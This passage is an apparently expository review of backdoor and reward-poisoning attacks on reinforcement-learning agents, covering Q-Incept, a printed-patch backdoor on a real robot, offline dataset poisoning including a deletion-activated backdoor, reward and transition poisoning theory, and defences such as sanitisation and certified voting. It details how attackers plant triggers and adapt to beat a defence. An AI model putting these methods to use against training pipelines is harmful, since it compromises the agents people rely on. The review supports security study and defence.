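Adversarial Inception changes what appears to follow the target action instead of increasing the reward for it. Suppose a car in training drives straight and stays safely on the road. The attacker edits the record so that the car appears to have seen a sticker, turned right and then continued safely. The car learns that turning right at a sticker leads to a good outcome, even though it never turned right.

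In the idealised version, an agent that picks $a^+$ in a triggered state moves as if it had picked $a^*$, the best action in the corresponding clean state $s$. The attacker also adds a bonus $b \geq 0$ for the target action and a penalty $p \geq 0$ for any other action $a$. Then

$$Q(\tau(s), a^+) = Q(s, a^*) + b \;\geq\; Q(s, a) - p = Q(\tau(s), a)$$

because no action in $s$ is worth more than $a^*$. In the example above, the target action is now worth $9 + 1 = 10$ and the alternative 9. The first theorem states that the target action is optimal in every triggered state, for any policy and any discount factor. (Strictly, the inequality allows ties, which can occur when rewards are already at their ceiling.)

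The bonus and penalty must also leave the preceding state's value unchanged. A bonus of $b$ would raise that value by $\gamma b$, so the attacker subtracts $\gamma b$ from the preceding reward $\hat{r}$. That reward can't fall below the task's minimum reward $L$, which limits the bonus to $(\hat{r} - L)/\gamma$. Similarly, the penalty can't exceed $(U - \hat{r})/\gamma$, where $U$ is the task's maximum reward.

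The second theorem shows that a policy is optimal in the clean states of the poisoned task if and only if it is optimal in the original task. Substituting the best outcome can only raise a policy's value, and it doesn't change the value of an optimal policy, so no inferior policy can exceed that value. As with SleeperNets, the proofs concern optimal policies and assume that triggers never occur naturally. They also assume that the attacker knows the best action in every state.

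The practical attack, Q-Incept, has to estimate this, so it trains a second network on the agent's clean experience and uses it to find steps where the agent's action was unusually good or bad. If the action was good, the attacker replaces it with the target action and records the highest reward seen so far. If it was bad, the attacker keeps the action but records the lowest reward, so that ignoring the trigger appears to be a bad choice.

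Q-Incept's attacker therefore has less freedom over rewards than SleeperNets' but more access overall, since SleeperNets never edited actions. An intruder who can already rewrite observations and rewards would need little more access to edit actions too, but someone who only supplies the environment couldn't edit them at all. The second network also slows training. On Q*bert, the researchers measured 730 simulation steps per second with Q-Incept and 1,038 with SleeperNets, a drop that an owner might notice.

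### Results under the cap

Rathbun and colleagues compared the three attacks on seven tasks, using PPO as the learner and five random seeds. One of the tasks, CAGE-2, was not in the earlier comparison; in it, the agent defends a simulated computer network. All three attacks had to keep rewards within the range the attacker had observed, and the researchers set TrojDRL and SleeperNets to use as much of that range as possible. The table gives attack success rates at the higher of the two main poisoning rates for each task.

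| Task (target action) | Poisoning rate | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breakout (do nothing) | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Q*bert (move right) | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% |
| Frogger (move down) | 0.3% | 100% | 0% | 4.4% |
| Pacman (do nothing) | 0.3% | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% |
| Safety Car (accelerate) | 0.1% | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% |
| CAGE-2 (do nothing) | 1% | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
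| Highway Merge (merge right) | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

The attacks again performed similarly in Breakout, probably because a player can often do nothing for several steps without penalty. In Frogger, moving down at the wrong time can lose the game at once, and the capped versions of the older attacks almost never worked at this poisoning rate. Raising the rate did not reliably help them either, as SleeperNets reached 46% in Frogger at a poisoning rate of 0.1% but fell to zero at 0.3%.

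Most of Q-Incept's advantage comes from editing the recorded action, at least on CAGE-2. When the researchers stopped editing actions but still selected which steps to poison and altered the rewards, attack success fell below 5%.

The cap has little effect on the attack on Q*bert, where Q-Incept still reached a 98.3% success rate at a poisoning rate of 0.03%. The attack worked much less well on Highway Merge, where it failed more than a third of the time even with a tenth of all training steps poisoned. Agents learn that task within 100,000 steps, which leaves the attacker's second network little time to learn which actions are good. Training this network in advance raised the success rate to 93.4%, but the attacker then needs access to the clean task before the victim starts training, as in BadRL.

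Rathbun and colleagues describe the agents' normal returns as better than or comparable to those under the rival attacks. This is generous for Pacman, where the average return was 12% below SleeperNets' at the higher poisoning rate and 22% below at the lower one. The Pacman results vary a lot between seeds, so the true gap is uncertain.

The only defence they tested was Bharti and colleagues' method of sanitising observations. At its best setting, it cut Q-Incept's success rate on Q*bert to 18% while the agent still played well. The attacker then ran the same sanitisation on the trigger, found that it left a visible smudge in the corner of the image, and trained the agent to respond to the smudge. After that, every setting of the defence either let the attack through or ruined the agent's play.

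This shows that the defence fails against an attacker who knows about it and can reproduce it. It doesn't support the paper's wider conclusion, which also claims to have demonstrated shortcomings in a second defence, BIRD, although the paper reports no results for it. The researchers also didn't test the obvious countermeasure to their own idea, which is separately logging the actions sent to the environment and comparing them with the training record.

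### A simulator that leaves rewards alone

In *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun et al., 2026), the attacker controls the simulator, as TrojDRL's weak attacker does, but never changes the rewards.

The inequality above helps explain why an attacker may not need to change rewards. A Q-Incept attacker can only pretend that the target action led somewhere good, whereas a simulator can actually take the agent there. But without a bonus or a penalty ($b = p = 0$), this only makes the target action as good as the best alternative. To make the agent prefer the target action, the simulator would also have to make other actions lead to worse outcomes when the trigger is present.

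### A printed patch in front of a real robot

Almost all of these attacks have run only in simulation, where the policy's actions are carried out exactly. A real robot usually has a safety layer between the policy and the motors, which limits speed, smooths sudden changes and brakes before collisions. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Backdoor Attacks in Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a backdoor still works with such a layer in place on a TurtleBot3 Burger, a small wheeled robot common in research.

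The robot had to drive from a fixed starting point to a goal in a room with static obstacles. Its policy used a camera image and 36 distance readings from a lidar. The trigger was a printed patch on the floor in front of an obstacle, so the attacker could change part of the camera image but none of the lidar readings. Depending on the attack, the attacker wanted the robot to turn left, turn right, stop or drive straight at the obstacle when the patch came into view.

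A fixed patch looks different when the viewing angle or lighting changes. Huang and colleagues therefore trained a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to produce many variants of the patch, and distorted these further to imitate changes in distance, lighting and wear. They inserted the variants at the 5% of training steps with the largest advantages, positive or negative, since those steps change the policy most. All training took place in simulation. For the real-world test, they printed a single patch and varied the robot's initial orientation.

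The backdoored robot reached its goal in 89.1% of trials without the patch, compared with 91.1% for a clean robot. When the patch was present, it carried out the attacker's behaviour in 83.5% of trials, compared with 57.0% for BadRL, 34.5% for TrojDRL and 21.3% for SleeperNets. When the researchers trained the robot with TRPO, another on-policy algorithm, the new attack had a success rate of 76.3%, compared with 46.5% for the best rival attack.

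The paper does not give the number of trials behind these percentages, so readers cannot calculate their margins of error. The 2-point gap in normal performance could easily be noise, while the 26-point gap between the new attack and BadRL is less likely to be noise but would still be uncertain with only a few dozen trials.

Huang and colleagues argue that the safety layer weakens earlier attacks and that their own attack overcomes it. They never ran the attacks with the layer switched off, so they can't separate its effect from that of the camera. Their tests suggest the camera is responsible, because success fell from 83.5% to 43.4% when they replaced the generated variants with one fixed patch and left the safety layer unchanged. Three of the four target behaviours also needn't conflict with collision avoidance, since a robot may reasonably stop or turn in front of an obstacle. The paper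 shows one sequence in which the robot drives into an obstacle, but gives no separate success rate for that behaviour.

The attack also requires more access than its stated threat model allows. Under that model, the attacker can only insert triggered samples into a small part of the training data and cannot change the reward function. But the method starts from a trained clean policy, reads the learner's advantage estimates, and adds a term to the training objective that pushes the policy towards the target behaviour. Only someone who runs the training, or controls the software that does, could do this. The experiment is good evidence that a backdoor can work on a physical robot, but much weaker evidence of what an attacker with little access could achieve.

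### Poisoned datasets

With offline learners, the attacker can instead poison the stored records used for training, which may come from many contributors. *UBA-ORL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) credits BAFFLE, a 2024 attack by Gong and colleagues, as the first to plant a backdoor this way. The attacker adds a trigger to some of the recorded observations, replaces the actions with those of a deliberately bad agent, and raises the rewards. The victim then trains on the dataset with an algorithm of its own choice.

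Offline algorithms can't try an action to see what happens, so they avoid actions that the data doesn't support, which might make them harder to backdoor. CQL (conservative Q-learning) lowers its value estimates for such actions, BCQ (batch-constrained Q-learning) considers only actions similar to recorded ones, and IQL (implicit Q-learning) never evaluates unseen actions.

Zhao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *CS-GBA*, designed a successor to BAFFLE to get past this caution. Their attack makes three changes:

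- It poisons the records that a separately trained network predicts worst, because these produce the largest updates.
- Its trigger sets one sensor reading to a high but normal value and leaves related readings alone. Each number looks ordinary, but the combination is rare.
- Its harmful actions are small modifications of the recorded ones, so they stay close to actions the data supports.

The poisoned record keeps the original next state, so the learner trains on a bad action paired with the outcome of the original action, much as in Adversarial Inception.

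The tests used three simulated robots from D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. CS-GBA poisoned 5% of the records and BAFFLE 10%. On a two-legged walker trained with CQL, the return without a trigger was about 3,400 under both attacks. When the trigger appeared on every tenth step, the return fell to 452 with CS-GBA and 1,336 with BAFFLE. When it appeared only on every twentieth step, the CS-GBA agent still scored 3,166. But a single burst of five consecutive triggered steps cut that agent's return to 1,973, while the BAFFLE agent still scored 3,258. On another robot, HalfCheetah, the two attacks were almost equally effective against CQL, reducing the return from about 4,700 to 2,873 with CS-GBA and 2,944 with BAFFLE.

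On the one-legged Hopper, BAFFLE reduced the CQL agent's normal return to 951, about half its usual level, which would have exposed the attack. BAFFLE's larger budget or its trigger is a likelier cause than its random choice of records, which Zhao and colleagues blame. Their explanation is contradicted by their own control experiments, in which CS-GBA with randomly chosen records kept a normal return of 1,989 at a 5% budget, while the full CS-GBA fell to 937 at 10%. All these BAFFLE figures come from Zhao and colleagues, who developed its successor, and their tables give averages without any measure of spread.

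CS-GBA also requires more access than poisoning random records. An attacker who poisons random records might only need to contribute to the dataset, but a CS-GBA attacker must read the entire dataset to find the most influential 5% and then edit other people's entries.

### A backdoor that a deletion request switches on

Wang and colleagues consider a contributor who can upload episodes and later withdraw some of them, as privacy rules may allow. The contributor uploads two batches with the same trigger. One pairs it with bad actions and the other with normal actions, both at high reward, so the trigger has little effect after training. The contributor then asks the provider to delete the batch with normal actions, and the deletion activates the backdoor.

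The experiments covered two simulated robots and three learning algorithms. A trigger lasting up to ten steps reduced the return by 10% on average before the deletion and by about 33% after the provider retrained without the second batch. In the clearest case, Hopper trained with the TD3+BC algorithm, the trigger lowered the return by 173 points before the deletion and 934 after retraining. When the same number of clean episodes was deleted instead, the trigger lowered it by 244 points, so removing the camouflage explains most of the change.

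Some of the six cases are less clear. With IQL on Hopper, the trigger already reduced the agent's return by 26% before the deletion, so a careful tester might have found it. The largest reported increase, on the walker with BCQ, is mostly an artefact of the measure, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The gap widened mainly because the agent's normal return rose from 1,716 to 2,654, while its triggered return barely changed (1,822 before and 1,777 after).

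Retraining from scratch takes a lot of computation, so providers may prefer to adjust the existing model until it behaves as if it had never been trained on the deleted data. One such method, TrajDeleter, was tested in three of the six cases and produced 69–91% of the increase that full retraining did.

The attack works only if the provider tracks batches separately and lets a contributor delete one while leaving the other. A provider that deleted all of a contributor's data at once would remove the backdoor along with its camouflage. Wang and colleagues suggest auditing the model before and after each deletion, though an auditor who doesn't know the trigger would struggle to know what to look for.

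### Access and defences compared

| Attack | Access required | What the attacker alters | Test environment | Defences tried |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-Incept (Rathbun and colleagues) | Write access to training records after each episode | Observations, recorded actions, and rewards within the normal range | Seven simulated tasks | Sanitisation, which worked until the attacker adapted the trigger |
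| Floor patch (Huang and colleagues) | Some training data as stated, but control of training as carried out | Camera images and the training objective | TurtleBot3 in a room | None, though the ordinary safety layer stayed on |
| BAFFLE, as rerun by Zhao and colleagues | Ability to add or edit dataset records | Observations, actions and rewards in 10% of records | Three simulated robots | None beyond the learners' own caution |
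| CS-GBA (Zhao and colleagues) | Ability to read and edit the whole dataset | Observations, actions and rewards in 5% of records | Three simulated robots | None beyond the learners' own caution |
| UBA-ORL (Wang and colleagues) | Right to upload episodes and delete a chosen batch | Observations, actions and rewards in the attacker's own episodes | Two simulated robots | None |

Zhao and colleagues call CQL the strongest defence against data poisoning, but its designers meant it to handle gaps in unpoisoned data. An attack that beats CQL may therefore still fail against a defence built for poisoned data. None of the four papers tests adversarial training.

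Most of these attackers also need a way to show the agent the trigger after deployment, which is harder on real systems than in simulations. For Safety Car and CAGE-2, Rathbun and colleagues added a yes/no field to the observation so that the trigger would never be confused with normal data. The trigger in *UBA-ORL* sets six velocity readings to fixed values. To reproduce that on a real machine, an attacker would have to tamper with its sensors or the software that reads them. Wang and colleagues note that redundant sensors and checks for physically inconsistent readings would make this harder. Of the triggers in the table, only the floor patch has worked outside a simulator.

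## Poisoning one agent's rewards without a trigger

An attacker who installs a whole target policy doesn't need to show the agent a trigger, because the agent follows that policy from the start. But any tester can see the bad behaviour, so the attack suits cases where the owner can't easily tell a bad policy from a good one, or where the agent keeps learning after release. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of systems whose rewards come from users' clicks, purchases or expressed mood. An outsider can change those rewards just by using the product.

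### The smallest change that installs a policy

Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, attack a learner that trains on a stored dataset. From the records, the learner estimates how often each action leads to each state and what it pays on average, and then computes the optimal policy for that estimated environment. The attacker can read the dataset and knows how the learner makes its estimates, but edits only the rewards. If $r^0$ is the list of original rewards, $r$ the edited list and $\pi^\dagger$ the target policy, the attacker solves

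$$\min_r \; \lVert r - r^0 \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad Q(s, \pi^\dagger(s)) \geq Q(s,a) + \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } s \text{ and all } a \neq \pi^\dagger(s)$$

where $Q$ comes from the edited rewards. The margin $\varepsilon$ rules out ties, so the target policy is the only optimal one. The attacker chooses how to measure the size of the change, for instance by its Euclidean length or by the largest single edit.

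Suppose an agent has two actions. Action $a$ gives a reward of 0 and then a reward of 1 one step later, while action $b$ gives a reward of 0.2 and ends the episode. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $a$ has a value of 0.9, so an attacker who wants $b$ to be better by 0.1 has to raise its reward from 0.2 to 1.0. With $\gamma = 0.5$, $a$ has a value of 0.5, so the attacker only has to raise $b$'s reward to 0.6. The second attack needs a smaller change because $a$'s reward of 1 comes a step later and is discounted more heavily.

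If the attacker measures the total change by Euclidean length, several small edits are better than one large edit to $b$'s reward. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the smallest attack raises $b$'s reward to 0.485, lowers $a$'s immediate reward to −0.285 and lowers the later reward to 0.744. Then $b$ is worth 0.485 and $a$ about 0.385. The total change has length 0.48, compared with 0.8 for editing $b$'s reward alone.

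Ma and colleagues prove that an attacker can install any target policy by editing rewards. The attacker can set the reward to $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$ for the target action in every state and to $-\gamma\varepsilon$ for every other action. Every state then has value $\varepsilon$, regardless of where the actions lead, so the target action has value $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon + \gamma\varepsilon = \varepsilon$ and the others have value $-\gamma\varepsilon + \gamma\varepsilon = 0$. This crude attack overwrites the entire reward function, but since a solution exists and the problem is convex, a standard solver can find the solution that changes the rewards least.

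In the experiments, the attacker often needed to change the rewards only slightly. One victim learned to steer a simulated vehicle from 400 records. The attacker made the vehicle stop one unit from its intended destination by changing the rewards by a vector of length 0.73, compared with 112.94 for the original rewards. In a grid world where the agent had to reach a goal, the attacker diverted it onto a longer path with a change of length 2.64, compared with 21.61 for the original rewards.

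These ratios poorly predict what an owner would notice. Most of the grid-world change came from adding 2.139 to one reward at the goal, where the true reward after arrival is always 0. An owner who knew that rule could have found the edit by checking a single record.

### Changing where actions lead

In *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) let the attacker change transitions instead of rewards. They argue that this is more natural in some applications, such as stock control, where supply and demand determine the next state. The attacker knows the true environment but not the victim's learning algorithm. The victim maximises average reward per step, without discounting.

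Rakhsha and colleagues prove that, to ensure the target policy beats every other policy, the attacker need only check that it beats those that differ from it in a single state. In a task with 100 states and two actions, this means checking 100 policies instead of $2^{100} - 1$.

Reward poisoning is always possible in their setting too, but transition poisoning may not be. If every state and action gives the same reward, it makes no difference where the actions lead. In the discounted example, transition poisoning works, but only up to a limit. An attacker who can change only $a$'s destination could send the agent to a worthless ending eight times out of nine, which reduces $a$'s value from 0.9 to 0.1 and makes $b$ better by 0.1. But $b$ is worth 0.2 and $a$ can't be worth less than 0, so the margin can't exceed 0.2.

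Rakhsha and colleagues' general construction similarly finds the state with the lowest value under the target policy and makes competing actions lead there more often. They tested both kinds of attack on a chain of four states, where the target policy was always to move right. The reward attack worked at every margin they tried, up to 1, while the transition attack became impossible above a margin of 0.85.

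### Attacking an agent that is still learning

The best attack on an agent that learns as it acts differs from the best attack on a stored dataset, because the attacker must intervene at each step where it alters the reward or transition, rather than editing the data once.

Suppose the agent in the example plays 10,000 episodes and chooses $b$ in all but 100 of them. An attacker who raises $b$'s reward by 0.8 changes the reward in the 9,900 episodes where the agent chooses $b$, for a total change of 7,920. An attacker who instead lowers $a$'s reward by 0.8 creates the same margin but changes the reward only in the 100 episodes where the agent chooses $a$, for a total change of 80.

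Rakhsha and colleagues use this principle and leave the target actions untouched. They assume a no-regret learner, whose total shortfall against the best policy grows more slowly than the number of steps. The poisoning makes the target policy the best one, so the learner deviates from it less and less often, and the average amount of poisoning per step falls to zero. Their bound on these deviations is proportional to the learner's regret, so a more efficient learner may well require less poisoning. In their simulations, attacks designed for a stored dataset also forced the target policy on an online learner, but the total amount of poisoning kept rising in proportion to time.

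These attacks are non-adaptive, because the change to each reward depends only on what happens in the environment. Zhang and colleagues study an adaptive attacker who also reads the agent's current table of $Q$ values. The attacker can change each reward by at most $B$, and tries to minimise the number of steps on which the agent's table does not match the target policy. The agent uses Q-learning, which updates the table after every step and occasionally takes a random action to explore.

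Their fast attack changes each reward just enough to move the desired action to the top of the table, or an unwanted action below the desired one. It targets states one at a time, starting with the one furthest from the agent's starting point, and uses temporary rewards to lead the agent there. A non-adaptive attacker must wait for the agent to reach those states by chance.

On a chain of five states, the non-adaptive attack needed about 9,430 steps with a limit of $B = 0.2$, while the adaptive attack needed about 30 with a limit of $B = 1$, which is as large as the biggest genuine reward in the task. In a fairer test on chains of 3 to 12 states, both attacks had the same high limit. The number of steps the best non-adaptive attack needed still grew roughly exponentially with chain length, while the number for the adaptive attack grew linearly. With $B = 0.1$ on the five-state chain, the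 adaptive attacks were no better than the non-adaptive ones.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that a small enough $B$ makes the agent safe from adaptive attacks as well. Changing every reward by at most $B$ shifts any $Q$ value by at most $B/(1-\gamma)$, because $B + \gamma B + \gamma^2 B + \dots = B/(1-\gamma)$. The gap between two actions can therefore shrink by at most twice that amount. If $g$ is the smallest gap between the best and second-best action in any state, the agent eventually learns the optimal policy whenever

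$$B < \frac{(1-\gamma)\, g}{2}$$

They prove that an attack is possible if $B$ exceeds $(1+\gamma)g^\dagger/2$, where $g^\dagger$ is the largest advantage that any other action has over a target action. In the example with $\gamma = 0.9$, both gaps are 0.7, so the agent is certainly safe below 0.035 and certainly vulnerable above 0.665, but the guarantees don't settle the wide range in between. The true threshold is about 0.24, because an attacker who changes all three rewards by $B$ in the most harmful direction closes the gap by $2.9B$.

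Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards so that the best action is better by a large margin. Multiplying every reward by ten would widen the margin tenfold, but this helps only if the attacker's limit stays fixed in absolute terms. If the attacker can change a reward by half its normal range, that limit also grows tenfold and cancels the benefit.

Attackers can succeed without the deep access needed to read the agent's value table. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an attack on a sequence of agents by someone who initially knows neither the environment nor the agents' algorithms, and proves that this attack does nearly as well as the best attack with full knowledge. In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Xu, Zeng and Singh aim only to make the agent perform badly. They do this to deep learners such as DQN and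 PPO by corrupting the rewards at a small fraction of training steps, also without knowing the algorithm or the environment's dynamics.

### Which tasks resist cheap poisoning

The attacks on small tasks succeed partly because the attacker can change the reward of each action in each state separately. Learners on larger tasks have to generalise, so what they see after one action affects their predictions about others. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) show in *When Can You Poison Rewards?* that, as a result, getting a learner to adopt some target policies can require a lot of tampering with its rewards.

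The setting is a linear MDP, in which a list of $d$ features $\phi(s,a)$ describes each action in each state, and both rewards and transition probabilities are linear in those features. The reward is $\phi(s,a) \cdot \theta$, where the weights $\theta$ can differ between the steps of an episode. An attack is efficient if its total cost grows more slowly than the number of episodes and the agent follows the target policy in all but a vanishing share of episodes.

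A one-step task with one feature shows how limited tampering with rewards can fail. Suppose the feature is 0.5 for action $b$ and 1 for action $a$, and $\theta = 0.4$, so the reward is 0.2 for $b$ and 0.4 for $a$. The attacker wants the agent to choose $b$, and can limit the tampering only by leaving $b$'s reward unchanged. But every unaltered reward for $b$ is evidence that $\theta = 0.4$, from which the learner predicts a reward of 0.4 for $a$. To reverse the preference, the attacker would have to push the estimate of $\theta$ below zero, and would need more and more false rewards for $a$ as unaltered ones for $b$ accumulated.

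In the general test, the attacker looks for false weights $\theta^\dagger$ that give the largest margin $\varepsilon$:

$$\max_{\varepsilon,\, \theta^\dagger} \; \varepsilon \quad \text{subject to} \quad \begin{cases} Q^\dagger(s, \pi^\dagger(s)) \geq Q^\dagger(s,a) + \varepsilon & \text{for all } a \neq \pi^\dagger(s) \\ \phi(s, \pi^\dagger(s)) \cdot \theta^\dagger = \phi(s, \pi^\dagger(s)) \cdot \theta \\ \lVert \theta^\dagger \rVert \leq \sqrt{d} \end{cases}$$

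Here $Q^\dagger$ is the action value under the false weights, and the first two conditions apply in every state that the target policy visits. The first gives the target action the highest value, the second leaves that action's reward unchanged, and the third keeps the false weights within the normal range. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues prove that a small-budget attack exists if and only if the largest $\varepsilon$ is above zero, which a standard solver can check.

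They call tasks that fail the test "intrinsically robust", but what they prove is narrower. The result concerns one target policy at a time, so a task may resist one target and not another. An attacker whose budget grows in proportion to the number of episodes may still succeed. A positive result covers every no-regret learner, but the proof of the negative result relies on one algorithm, LSVI-UCB, so other learners could be easier to attack.

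The experiments used three simulated control tasks: a two-legged runner called Half-Cheetah, a car that must climb a hill, and a pendulum. None of these is a linear MDP, so the researchers trained a network to find a linear representation of each task and applied the test to that representation. The target policies made the runner go backwards, the car climb the opposite hill and the pendulum stay at a right angle. For each task, they collected 100 representations that the test labelled vulnerable and 100 that it labelled robust, and attacked each for up to 20,000 episodes.

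| Task | Labelled vulnerable: attacker achieved the goal | Labelled robust: attacker failed to achieve the goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 93% |

The test predicted an attack's success very well and its failure slightly less well. The attacker still achieved the goal in 7–12% of the cases labelled robust, so the label doesn't guarantee robustness.

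The label also describes the learned representation rather than Half-Cheetah itself. The same task came out as vulnerable in some runs and robust in others, because training the network involves chance and produced a different representation each time. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues acknowledge that guarantees may not carry over to the original task, yet they conclude that their test accurately predicts attacks in the original environments. Their experiments support that conclusion only for the representations. This could still be useful, since a developer might be able to choose a representation that makes the most likely attacks harder.

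### Reasoning back to the true rewards

Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, base a defence on the assumption that the attacker changes rewards as little as possible. Such an attacker stops as soon as the target policy has the required margin over the alternatives. If an action in the poisoned data is worse than the chosen one by exactly that margin, the attacker may have created that gap.

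Take a single choice between two actions and a margin of 0.1. The poisoned rewards are 0.3 for $a$ and 0.4 for $b$. An attacker minimising Euclidean length would have split the change equally, so the true rewards must be $0.3 + x$ for $a$ and $0.4 - x$ for $b$, with $x$ unknown but not negative. An agent that chooses $a$ with probability $p$ truly earns on average

$$p(0.3 + x) + (1-p)(0.4 - x) = 0.4 - 0.1p + x(2p - 1)$$

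If $p$ is below one half, a large $x$ makes the agent's expected reward arbitrarily low. If $p$ is at least one half, the worst case is $x = 0$, which gives $0.4 - 0.1p$. This is highest at $p = 0.5$, so the agent should toss a coin, which earns 0.35 on average whatever the attacker did. If the true rewards were 0.6 for $a$ and 0.1 for $b$, an undefended agent would choose $b$ and earn 0.1. Without any poisoning, tossing a coin would earn 0.05 less than choosing $b$.

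For a full MDP, the defender solves

$$\max_\pi \; \min_R \; \rho_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{R} = \mathcal{A}(R, \pi^\dagger, \varepsilon)$$

where $\rho_R(\pi)$ is the policy's expected discounted return under rewards $R$, multiplied by $1-\gamma$. The constraint keeps only those rewards $R$ that the attack $\mathcal{A}$ would have turned into the poisoned rewards $\hat{R}$. The defender can find $\pi^\dagger$ by computing the optimal policy for $\hat{R}$. Banihashem and colleagues reduce the problem to one with linear constraints and prove that the resulting policy earns at least as much under the true rewards as it appears to earn under the poisoned ones.

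On a chain of four states, the optimal policy scored 0.34 and the defended one 0.03. The attacker's policy seems to have scored −0.42; the paper lists its scores under the true and poisoned rewards as 0.11 and −0.42, but the surrounding text makes sense only if these are swapped. The defence recovered a little over half of the score lost to the attack. It also improved on the undefended agent in two larger tasks, with 9 and 18 states, provided the defender did not underestimate the margin.

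A real defender doesn't know the margin and has to guess an upper limit. If the guess is too low, the defence does nothing and the agent follows the attacker's policy. If it is too high and nobody has attacked, the agent may abandon an optimal policy. An attacker who knows the guess can choose a margin above it, though this requires changing the rewards more. In some poisoned tasks, the defended agent does worse than an undefended one under some of the possible true rewards. Adding random noise to the rewards after the attack also weakened the defence, because noise blurs the exact margins that reveal the tampering, but the defended agent still did better than the undefended one.

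*Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning* (Nika, Singla and Radanovic, 2023) models the contest between an adaptive attacker and a defender as a game of $T$ rounds. One of the paper's defences learns which parameter to use during the game. Its total shortfall against a defence that always uses the optimal parameter grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, so its average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

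### How this differs from adversarial training

Like adversarial training, Banihashem and colleagues' defence optimises for the worst case within a set of possibilities. In Mądry and colleagues' formula, the trainer chooses a set of changes that an attacker might later make to clean inputs. Banihashem and colleagues' defender instead assumes that the attack has already happened, and uses the poisoned rewards to work out the set of possible true rewards.

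The procedures also differ, because Banihashem and colleagues solve one optimisation problem exactly instead of generating attacks to train on. This gives them a proof, whereas adversarial training usually has only experimental support. However, their method requires a complete table of states and actions and an attacker who behaves as assumed. They leave large tasks with neural networks to future work.

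They compare their defence only with an undefended agent and the optimal policy, not with adversarial training. Ma, Rakhsha, Zhang, Aguilar Escamilla and their colleagues test attacks but no defences. The "AT" baseline in Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues' experiments is Adaptive Target, a rival attack, not adversarial training.

### Limiting how much one record can do

Banihashem and colleagues describe corruption-robust learning as assuming that the attacker can corrupt only a limited number of episodes, but can corrupt those in any way. The defender doesn't need to guess the attacker's goal or margin. Banihashem and colleagues' own defence makes almost the opposite assumption. It puts no limit on how many rewards the attacker changes, but fails if the attacker doesn't keep those changes small in the expected way.

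Certification also relies on a limit. *COPA* (2022) presents what it describes as the first framework for certifying offline reinforcement learners against poisoning. It combines several policies, using any of three methods, and certifies both that poisoning would not change the agent's action in a given state and that it would not push the agent's total reward below some bound.

Combining policies by vote can produce such a certificate. Suppose a developer splits a dataset into 50 parts, trains one policy on each and lets them vote on every action. Editing one record can change at most one vote. If 40 policies vote to brake and 10 to accelerate, an attacker has to corrupt at least 15 parts to force a tie, so the car will brake despite any attack on 14 records or fewer, including attacks that haven't been invented yet.

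The certificate shows that a small attack can't change the decision, not that braking is right. It also doesn't protect against an attacker who makes tiny edits across the whole dataset, as Ma and colleagues did with the simulated vehicle, because a defence that counts altered records would have to treat nearly all of the data as corrupt.

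## A backdoor triggered by an opponent's behaviour

Most of the backdoors described so far need someone to tamper with the agent's sensors or put an object in front of them. In a two-player game, the opponent is already in view, so its movements can serve as the trigger. In 2021, Wang and colleagues built BackdooRL, which they describe as the first attack of this kind. An attacker who relies on movements has limited control over what the agent observes. In their example, someone driving near a self-driving car can't make a landmark disappear from its camera image. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) calls such triggers "sequential" because they extend over several steps, and calls a patch of pixels an "instant" trigger.

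### Building the losing policy and hiding it

In BackdooRL, the attacker is the developer who trains the policy. One wrong action rarely loses a match, so the victim has to keep misbehaving for many steps, but the opponent should show the trigger only briefly to avoid suspicion. The victim therefore has to remember the trigger after the opponent stops showing it. Wang and colleagues used an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that carries information from one step to the next. Its memory fades within a few hundred steps, so the victim also has to lose quickly.

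The attack has three stages:

1. **Train a policy that loses fast.** The developer fixes the opponent's policy and trains an agent to maximise $\sum_t \gamma^t (c - r_t)$, where $r_t$ is the game's ordinary reward and $c$ is a negative constant. The minus sign makes the agent try to lose, and the constant penalises every step it takes to do so.
2. **Combine it with a winning policy.** The developer writes a program that follows the losing policy once the opponent has shown the trigger, and a normal winning policy otherwise. A user could spot this switch in the code, so the developer uses the program only to play matches and record them. The recordings leave out the switch.
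3. **Imitate the combination.** The LSTM learns to copy the recorded actions by supervised learning. To predict them, it has to recognise the trigger from the opponent's movements and remember it.

The first stage is the one that Wang and colleagues call "adversarial training", because they adapted it from work on adversarial policies.

The trained policies lost in 12–51% fewer steps than a motionless agent. Standing still would be a simpler way to lose, but it can be slow. For example, in a race between two ant-like robots, a motionless ant blocks its opponent's path.

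### Results in four games

The researchers tested BackdooRL on simulated robots in four games. In the two versions of Run to Goal, one with four-legged "ants" and one with humanoids, two robots race to opposite finish lines. In You Shall Not Pass, one humanoid tries to get past another. In Sumo, a humanoid wins if it has touched its opponent and is still standing after the opponent falls. In every game, the opponent triggered the backdoor by standing still for a while. The table shows the victim's results over 1,000 matches per game, first without the trigger and then with it.

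| Game | Wins | Losses | Ties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run to Goal (ants) | 49.9% → 23.8% | 45.0% → 73.8% | 5.1% → 2.4% |
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 47.1% → 9.9% | 52.2% → 20.8% | 0.7% → 69.3% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.9% → 17.0% | 50.1% → 83.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Sumo | 28.1% → 10.9% | 29.7% → 34.4% | 42.2% → 54.7% |

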